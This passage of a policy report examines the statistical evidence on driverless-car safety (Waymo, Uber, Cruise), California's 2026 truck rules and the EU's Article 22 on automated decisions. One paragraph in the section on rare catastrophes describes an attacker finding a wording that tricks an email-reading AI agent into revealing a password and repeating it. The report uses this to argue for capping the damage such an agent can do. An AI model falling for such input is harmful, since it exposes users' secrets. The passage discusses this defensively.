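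These are the company's own calculations, although it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars to the federal government at the time, while people often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

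In the study, driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

Chance alone makes crash counts vary by roughly their square root, which is 8 for a count of 64. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 times that distance either way, from about 48 to 80 crashes. The exact method for small counts gives 49 to 82, or 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. If the researchers classified the crashes correctly, Waymo's rate was therefore between 60 and 76 per cent below the human rate.

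The intervals for single cities, calculated in the same way, are wider:

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
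| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure, which IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives as 4 per cent higher, is almost useless as evidence because it rests on two crashes. The true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. It would be misleading for an opponent of driverless cars to quote the Austin figure alone, or for a company to use the overall figure to claim that its cars were already proven in Austin.

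The result depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a crash. They excluded 308 minor driverless incidents. Including them all would have raised Waymo's rate to 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure, but it would also have compared scraped bumpers with crashes serious enough for a police report. Waymo's rate would have matched that of human drivers if 139 of the 308 had been reportable. An error that large seems unlikely, especially because the researchers counted every uncertain case as a crash.

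The choice of human benchmark matters too. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with drivers who have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Teoh and colleagues don't adjust for unreported crashes, and they include Oakland and other surrounding areas. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes. Across all cities, Waymo calculates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues calculate 81 per cent fewer. That agreement is reassuring, although both calculations depend on mileage figures and crash reports that Waymo supplied.

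This evidence covers only Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for its competitors because those companies did not publish comparable mileage.

### What these comparisons leave out

Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study. Waymo's own comparison also covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles. A legislator deciding about heavy trucks on highways has almost no direct evidence from either.

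**Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes that its cars cause without being touched.** Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo seemed to be at fault, it had usually stopped in the wrong place. In October 2025, one stopped in the right lane of a freeway just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nobody touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes this crash. Police data also omit human drivers in the same position, so the rule treats both sides equally, but it favours a car whose typical mistake is to get in other people's way.

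Empty cars have no occupants to injure, but this explains only a small part of the difference between Waymo's injury rate and the human rate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and only 6 of those led to a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. If crashes involving empty cars had led to injuries as often as the others, the total with injuries would have risen from 21 to about 29, which would still be about 66 per cent below the human rate. Empty cars don't affect the comparison of all crashes, which includes those without injuries.

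The human benchmark is an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, distracted or tired. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Removing those crashes while leaving the mileage unchanged would lower the human death rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles and raise the required test distance from 275 million miles to about 466 million. This adjustment is rough because nobody knows how far drunk people drive. Comparing with the average driver makes sense if a robotaxi replaces average drivers, but a driverless truck would replace a professional with a commercial licence, who ought to be better than average.

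An oversight mandate raises the separate question of whether the same car is safer with someone supervising it. Teoh and colleagues found another 25 reportable Waymo crashes that did not happen in driverless operation, but they had no matching mileage figures and so could not compare crash rates. A supervisor can cause a crash. Understanding AI describes a safety driver for another company, May Mobility, who fell asleep with a hand resting on the steering wheel. The car could not steer, and it hit a fire hydrant.

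Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, and a new version might have a fault that the old ones did not. Waymo rightly argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few to analyse. At its current pace, Waymo covers 3.9 million miles in about a week, so it can soon find out whether an update has made injuries much more common. It would need more than a year to find out the same about deaths, and by then it would probably have changed the software again.

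An overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a June recall after Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures. Waymo had earlier changed its software to stop cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator began investigating whether that change had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these failures would not have shown up in its crash rate.

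### What Waymo's record says about deaths

Waymo has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but not without a death. Understanding AI mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025 and was thrown into the path of another car. A man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Dallas death happened after the period and outside the five areas that Waymo's figures cover.

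Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but the human figures also include drivers who were not to blame. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles away from freeways, which would mean about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo counts about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, and doesn't publish how many were fatal. If one was, extending the zero-failure rule to one failure gives an upper limit of 4.7 fatal crashes, below the six expected of human drivers. If all three were, the limit is 7.8, and Waymo's fatal crash rate could be as high as theirs. Waymo's count may also be too low, because it leaves out crashes for which it has not obtained the police report.

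Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. A lower death rate is likely, given how few serious crashes its cars have had, but this inference could be wrong if the cars' rare failures are unusually deadly.

### How earlier evidence reduces the miles needed

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven, but a regulator may also have simulations, track tests, the car's record on minor crashes and the history of earlier versions. With Bayesian statistics, the regulator can use this evidence to set a starting probability that the car is safe, then update it as the miles accumulate.

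Suppose the regulator considers only two possibilities. Either the car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, as the company claims, or it is the same as the human rate. A safe car is more likely to complete a long run without a death, so each such mile slightly raises the odds that the company is right:

odds after n miles = odds before × e^((H − g)n)

Here H is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and g is the claimed rate of 0.109. To become 95 per cent sure, the regulator needs odds of 19 to 1:

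| Probability, before the road test, that the company is right | Miles without a death needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore remove most of the 275 million miles. A regulator who starts out undecided still needs all of them, while one who starts out 95 per cent sure that the system is safe needs no road test, so the result depends mainly on whether the starting probability is justified.

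A company has an incentive to make that probability look high. Waymo reports that in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo built the simulation, and simulating crashes that people caused could not show whether the software would cause new kinds of crash. A regulator who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the simulator misses something important should not start with a probability of safety above 90 per cent on the simulator's evidence alone.

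A death also counts for more in this calculation. It is ten times as likely if the car has the human death rate than if the company is right, so one death divides the odds that the company is right by ten. A regulator who was 90 per cent confident in the company's claim would drop to about 47 per cent, and it would take another 235 million miles without a death to return to 90 per cent.

Earlier evidence can also help with the circular problem by justifying a small driverless trial that then produces better evidence. Suppose a car is twice as dangerous as a human driver, but nobody knows it yet. In a trial of 3.9 million miles, it would injure about six people on average, with roughly an 8 per cent chance of a death. The chance of no injuries would be only about one in 400, so the regulator would almost certainly notice the danger. But people would probably be hurt in the process, so the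 regulator should want good evidence from simulations and test tracks first. Companies often present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Rare catastrophes and deliberate attacks

The zero-failure rule assumes that each trial is independent. That is reasonable for most car crashes, but cars that share software or a network can all fail together. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. Millions of miles driven before such a failure provide little evidence about how often it happens, because the whole fleet counts as a single trial. An operator that has run for three years without a fleet-wide failure can rule out only rates above about one a year.

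Tests for worse disasters must run even longer. To show that an AI system controlling a power grid has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a national blackout in any year, a tester would need about 30,000 years of operation without one. Running the system on many grids would shorten the wait only if the grids were independent, and it would expose every grid to the risk being tested.

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials needed if engineers have strong reasons to think that a catastrophe is unlikely, but nearly all the confidence then comes from those reasons, which the operating record can barely test. The rate of smaller failures is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe unless both have the same causes. A grid controller might handle every routine fault well and still fail when faults combine in a way that has never occurred before.

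When someone attacks a system, its failures no longer happen at a stable rate. Suppose an AI agent reads three million ordinary customer emails without revealing a password. The rule gives a failure rate below one in a million for emails of that kind. But an attacker who finds a wording that tricks the agent can send it a thousand times, and it may work every time, because the three million emails weren't a fair sample of what an attacker would choose to send. Hiring people to attack the system before release can find weaknesses, but failing to find one doesn't establish how many remain.

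For these systems, a regulator can achieve more by limiting the damage a failure could do. If an agent can make at most ten payments a day of up to $1,000 each, an attacker who controls it completely can take no more than $10,000 a day. Engineers can test that limit directly, without estimating how often attackers will succeed, as long as the agent cannot change whatever enforces it.

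## How regulators decided on cars and trucks without drivers

California's legislature twice voted to require a person in every heavy self-driving truck, and the governor vetoed the bill both times. In 2026 the state instead adopted a form of staged permission, which lets a company remove the driver once its vehicles have covered a set distance and it has made a case that they are safe. Two earlier crashes, one with a safety driver aboard and one without, show the risks each policy has to address.

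### A safety driver who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the timing of the last six seconds:

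| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approached at about 45 mph | Looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but did not recognise her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Came out of a curve, with Herzberg entering the next lane | Still looking down, though an attentive driver could now have seen her |
| 1.2 | Determined that a crash was imminent and held back its brakes for one second | Still looking down |
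| About 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looked up |
| 0.02 | Did not brake hard | Began to steer |
| 0 | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The software failed in an ordinary situation. It could identify pedestrians, but Uber had not programmed it to expect them to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing that way. The software classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

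The supervision failed too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. This operator was streaming a television show and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera pointed at the operator.

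Uber's reliance on an operator also made the car less safe. The engineers delayed hard braking for a second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test equipment. Volvo's simulations suggest that an unmodified car might have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. Green's complaint that human oversight makes defective algorithms look acceptable applies to this car too.

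The crash that killed Herzberg supports rules about the quality of supervision. A law requiring a driver in the seat would not have saved her, because the car had one. Removing the driver would not have saved her either, since the car would still have hit her. When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. It also criticised Arizona for having no safety review before testing, and urged states to make companies submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

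### What Cruise's crash showed about empty cars

On 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for autonomous vehicles. The software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, Fortune (2024) reported.

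Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision. A person in the driver's seat would probably have realised that someone was under the car and not moved it, so this crash is one of the better arguments for having somebody aboard. Testing would probably have missed the fault, since Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving.

The next day Cruise briefed the DMV and other agencies. More than 100 Cruise employees, including some who gave the briefings, already knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) published. The briefers planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The DMV says the footage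 it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no evidence of an intention to mislead, but it did not interview the regulators. But Cruise later admitted giving the federal road safety regulator a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

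On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had been allowed to run cars without drivers for the three weeks since the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the company kept its permit to test with a safety driver. California could therefore require safety drivers in a fleet it no longer trusted without a general ban. But how quickly it could do so depended on how quickly it learned the facts, most of which were in the company's records.

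### The two vetoes

Ten days before the Cruise crash, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 316. The bill would have banned autonomous vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more from being tested or carrying goods or passengers on public roads without "a human safety operator physically present". It would also have stopped the DMV and the highway patrol from considering permits for driverless trucks until 2029. The state Senate had passed it 36 to 2, according to CDLLife's *Bill to outlaw self-driving semis without a human in the cab vetoed*.

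Newsom called the bill "unnecessary". Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* reports that a 2012 law already let the DMV write rules for these vehicles with the highway patrol, the federal regulator and other experts. On jobs, Newsom wrote that the administration had "long been concerned with the impact of technology on the future of work" (quoted in Worlab, 2023), and he asked the state's labour agency for advice. He thus left safety and employment to different agencies, whereas the bill would have addressed both by keeping a person in the cab.

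Newsom objected mainly to the legislature deciding a question it had already delegated to an agency, whereas Governor Polis of Colorado objected that a driver requirement would hold back innovation. Newsom's objection is reasonable if the agency is competent and well informed. Supporters of the bill could reply that in the Cruise case the agency had depended on the company's account of its own crash. They could also say that removing drivers from an entire occupation is a large enough decision that elected members should make it themselves.

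The legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024, and Newsom vetoed that too. Neither veto allowed driverless trucks onto California's roads, because the DMV's rules still excluded heavy autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers had warned that AB 316 would send the industry elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Require Drivers in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). The existing exclusion had already done so to some extent. FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California’s anti-autonomous truck bill* reports that Kodiak, a Californian developer of self-driving trucks, was concentrating on Texas, Oklahoma and Atlanta. Kodiak continued its work outside California, so the exclusion harmed the state more than the technology.

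### The 2026 procedure step by step

On 28 April 2026, the DMV lifted the exclusion of vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more and changed the rules for all autonomous vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. **Testing with a safety driver.** The company must complete 50,000 miles with light vehicles or 500,000 with heavy ones.
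2. **Driverless testing.** The company must complete the same distance again with nobody in the driver's seat.
3. **Deployment.** The company may apply to run a commercial service.

California therefore requires a million test miles for a heavy truck design before it can carry freight commercially without a driver. Only 200,000 of those miles have to be driven in California, according to a guide by the law firm Covington. Counting miles from other states saves companies from repeating tests, but miles on a straight Texas interstate are weak evidence that a truck can handle a Californian mountain pass in fog. Residents of other states also bear much of the risk of early testing.

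A company with only ten trucks, each covering 500 miles a day, could drive the half a million miles needed for a phase in 100 days. The earlier calculations showed that driving that far without a death proves almost nothing about the death rate, so the mileage requirement mainly checks for frequent faults, and most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

That document must explain how the vehicle works and give evidence on at least 14 subjects that the DMV specifies. The DMV evaluates the argument and may hire outside experts. Companies objected that the requirements go beyond the industry's usual definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection. The mandatory review provides some of what Arizona lacked in 2018, although its value depends on whether the DMV's reviewers can find weaknesses that the company missed or played down.

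The final decision still depends on the DMV's judgement. To allow deployment, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the vehicles do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington notes that the rules do not define the term. An official could require trucks to match the average driver, a sober professional or something better, so a company cannot know in advance which standard it must meet. Leaving the term undefined lets the DMV raise the standard as the technology improves, but also makes a bad decision harder to challenge.

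A permit covers only the operation the company described. The company needs a modified permit for seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation, and getting one requires more mileage and paperwork. This rule guards against a company testing its trucks only on quiet Sundays and then running them in weekday traffic, but it could also delay changes that make the trucks safer.

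The rules also add several ways to supervise driverless fleets. Police can send a company a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Emergency officials can order vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, as well as collisions and miles driven. These reports should help the DMV notice a problem before someone is hurt, but the DMV still relies on the companies to send them.

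The DMV may also limit a company's fleet size, its speeds, and where and in what weather it operates. These limits are useful because an official with weak evidence might hesitate to impose something as drastic as a full suspension. For example, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets.

### The people behind a driverless vehicle

The 2026 rules set licensing and training requirements for two kinds of remote worker. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions the industry generally uses, distinguishes them by whether they drive the vehicle. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time from another location. A remote assistant gives the software information or advice when it encounters something it cannot handle, for example by confirming that it may cross a solid line to get past a fallen tree. The software then carries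 out the manoeuvre.

A truck with a remote driver is under human control even though its cab is empty, while a truck with a remote assistant is unsupervised for most of its journey and gets human help only when it sends a request. A law that bans "driverless" trucks without making this distinction could accidentally forbid remotely driven trucks or allow remotely assisted ones. AB 316, like the Colorado bill, avoided the ambiguity by requiring the operator to be in the vehicle.

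Remote workers cannot replace an alert driver in every emergency. At 65 miles an hour, a truck travels about 95 feet a second, so it moves about 24 feet during even a quarter-second delay in a remote driver's video link. A remote assistant who must first understand an unfamiliar scene needs far longer to respond. The software must therefore handle sudden hazards by itself or bring the truck to a safe stop.

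The Cruise crash illustrates this limit. The car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet at no more than 7 miles an hour, which took at least two seconds. According to interview notes cited in the investigation that Cruise published, one remote assistance worker in Arizona saw the pedestrian thrown onto the car, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over". The investigating lawyers could not question either worker, so this evidence is weak. If the notes are accurate, the car dragged her even though people were watching remotely.

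A driverless fleet still depends on many workers. Cruise's support workers reached the crash scene within 10 to 15 minutes, and the company's emergency alert eventually went to more than 200 employees. California now requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to give them a way to override the vehicle. Support workers can limit the harm after a failure and get a stranded vehicle off the road. They do little to prevent the first impact, and preventing it is mostly what supporters of a driver in the cab want.

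### The Teamsters' lawsuit

On 5 August 2026, Teamsters California asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the new regulations. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) describes the case as procedural. The union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and failed to properly weigh the danger to other road users. The suit names several state agencies. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) points out that the next governor may inherit the conflict between labour and the technology industry.

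The DMV still issued its first heavy-vehicle permits within days of the suit, to Kodiak and its competitor Aurora. By 17 August Kodiak was testing a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Both companies must keep a safety driver behind the wheel. They must also stay off roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless the truck is taking a direct route between destinations. The court does not seem to have ruled on the suit by early December.

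A win for the union might not lead to a driver requirement. If the court found only that the DMV had skipped a study, the DMV could do the study and adopt the same rules again. If repeal brought back the old exclusion, even trucks with safety drivers would have to stop testing, which is stricter than AB 316 proposed.

### The argument about jobs

The Teamsters say the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives the figure as 200,000. Both figures are forecasts of what may happen if driverless trucks become common. The permits issued so far eliminate no driving jobs, since each truck still has a driver.

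The union has a good argument even if the true number is much lower. Cheaper freight would benefit millions of customers a little each, but drivers would bear the losses and might not find other work that pays as well. The new remote jobs may be fewer and far away. Cruise's cars drove in San Francisco, for example, while its remote assistants worked in Arizona. A state should at least estimate the losses before allowing driverless trucks, and the union says the DMV avoided doing that study.

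Companies answer that society has gained a great deal by letting transport change. Kodiak's chief executive called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The free-market R Street Institute points out in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) that the Teamsters themselves adapted to earlier technology. But the union's past success doesn't show that today's drivers would find equally good work.

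Legislators who want to protect incomes should compare a driver requirement with alternatives such as wage support, retraining or a gradual limit on fleet size. A requirement keeps people employed without waiting for a government programme to work, but it makes freight customers pay for a full-time driver even if the truck no longer needs one. It also leaves that driver monitoring the automation, a task at which the NTSB says people are "very poor".

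### The argument about safety

The safety argument for requiring a driver is stronger for heavy trucks than for cars. An 80,000-pound truck carries 20 times the energy of a 4,000-pound car at the same speed. The driverless safety record comes from cars on city streets, so it is weak evidence about heavy trucks. An experienced driver can also notice a shifting load, put out warning triangles after a breakdown and help at a crash. Unions and road-safety advocates can reasonably ask the companies for evidence about trucks before anyone else is exposed to the risk.

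The companies' best reply is that AB 316 would have required a driver until at least 2029 whatever the evidence showed, and would have blocked the driverless tests needed to produce that evidence. Herzberg's death shows that a person in the seat can provide less protection than lawmakers expect. If the state removes the driver in stages, it can stop after a bad result, whereas a fixed ban excludes trucks regardless of how safe they are.

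The NTSB's position is more demanding than either. It told the federal transport department that on-road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and that regulators need to define system safety before pilot tests begin. California's mandatory safety case partly meets this demand. For the first phase, a legislator who accepts the NTSB's findings should also want proof that the safety driver is watching, because a driver looking at a phone would satisfy a rule that required only presence. Kodiak and Aurora now depend on safety drivers.

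### Stricter and looser rules elsewhere

Senator Josh Hawley has announced a federal bill that would require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles. A national requirement would prevent companies from moving to a more permissive state, which is an advantage if driverless vehicles are dangerous everywhere. But it would end driverless services that already have a good record, and leave no American state where anyone could find out whether driverless trucks are safer.

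Texas requires much less than California. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, a company needs the state's authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must declare, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a safe condition if the automated system fails, and it must give first responders a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The law sets no minimum test mileage. Officials can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, so Texas relies mostly on correcting problems after they appear. This gets useful vehicles onto the road sooner, but officials may not act until someone has been hurt.

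Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more specific about the safety standard and who is responsible for failures. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than the human average. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a vehicle that travels with no one aboard in charge needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. The Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone is then killed or seriously injured. Those penalties would have given a company in Cruise's position a strong reason to tell regulators about the dragging. The government still has to set much of the detail through regulations, so there is little evidence yet of how well the Act works.

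The American federal government has not made a comparable choice. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, require companies to submit safety assessments before testing, and that it evaluate them. Seven years later, Covington still describes those assessments as voluntary and says that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them. NHTSA does require crash reports and can investigate defects. It also sets national vehicle standards, which may override California's requirements for a two-way voice link and a light showing that the automated system is on. Some federal policymakers have promised to overturn all the California rules. If they do so without replacing them with a federal review, companies could remove the driver without first convincing any regulator.

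## How lawmakers decided on automated decisions about people

When software decides who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, the usual harm is an unfair refusal, and the person refused may never learn the reason. The EU, Britain and California have each passed laws on how much human involvement these decisions need, and all three were still revising or arguing over them in 2026.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR forbids

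Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application is usually significant enough, while recommending a film is not. The text describes a right, but the EU's highest court treats it as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

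- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The exception for decisions authorised by law mostly helps public bodies. Germany, for example, lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer.

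The exceptions are easier for lenders to use than for employers. A lender can ask for consent, but an employer usually cannot rely on it, because regulators doubt that job applicants are free to refuse. The employer must then argue that automation is necessary, which is hard if a recruiter could read the applications. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to sift them, an argument that a company with fifty applicants could not use.

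### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use the scores when they decide on loans. One applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete incorrect data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the bank had refused the loan.

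If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 might not have applied to either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA could have said that it only supplied a number, and the bank could have said that its own staff made the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also said that accepting the argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

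The same reasoning could cover a firm that scores tenants for landlords or job applicants for employers. But the court did not say how heavily a decision must rely on the score. The ruling clearly applies if a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, but this is much less certain if it refuses 600 after looking at their savings and income. Even a high refusal rate does not prove reliance, because if the score is accurate, careful staff might refuse the same applicants without relying on it.

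### How a nominal reviewer can defeat the rule

Because Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by machine, a company can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. Suppose a lender's software refuses 3,000 applications and an employee clicks "confirm" on each one. The lender may claim that a human made the decisions. If a court accepts this, the applicants lose both the protection of the prohibition and the right to have somebody reconsider their case, which leaves them worse protected than if the lender had openly used no reviewer.

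The 2018 guidelines are meant to prevent this by requiring more than a token review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Whether Article 22 applies can depend on how much people were involved in a decision, and courts can disagree about that. Uber closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. In 2021, a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's claim that its staff had made the decisions. In 2023, an appeal court found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

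Outsiders can rarely tell whether a reviewer spent ten minutes or two seconds on a case, so people need access to the company's records. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access for this purpose. Changing that right could weaken Article 22 even if the article's own text stayed the same.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

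The European Commission proposed such a change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests on several new grounds, including that a request is not exclusively about data protection. A company might be able to use that ground against a driver who wants the data to prove unfair dismissal.

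The Commission also proposed two changes to Article 22 itself. The first would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed, but only under the three exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban. EDRi warned that automation could become the default for decisions about jobs and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Decisions outside the exceptions would still be forbidden, so the new wording might change courts' attitudes more than it changes which decisions are lawful.

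The second change would have a clearer effect. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by machine alone. Suppose a lender receives 200 applications a day, and two employees could handle them at three minutes per application. Under the current rules, a regulator can argue that automation is not necessary. Under the Commission's wording, it would no longer matter that employees could make the decisions.

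The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, resisted both changes. Its first draft dropped the restructuring of Article 22, and EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April 2026, the Council's *Explanatory Note* (2026) described a compromise that keeps "the prohibition with limited exemptions" but moves the second change into a recital, a non-binding passage that guides interpretation. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), follows this approach. It also lets a company refuse an access request as abusive only if it can demonstrate an abusive intention.

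Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticises the compromise from the other side of the debate. Barczentewicz considers the contract clarification the most useful part of the Commission's rewrite, but objects that the Council would leave the detailed criteria to the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national regulators. A lender could cite the recital in court, but would have less certainty than under the Commission's text.

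Member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations cannot begin until it does. As of early December 2026, the original Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling therefore remain in force.

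### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

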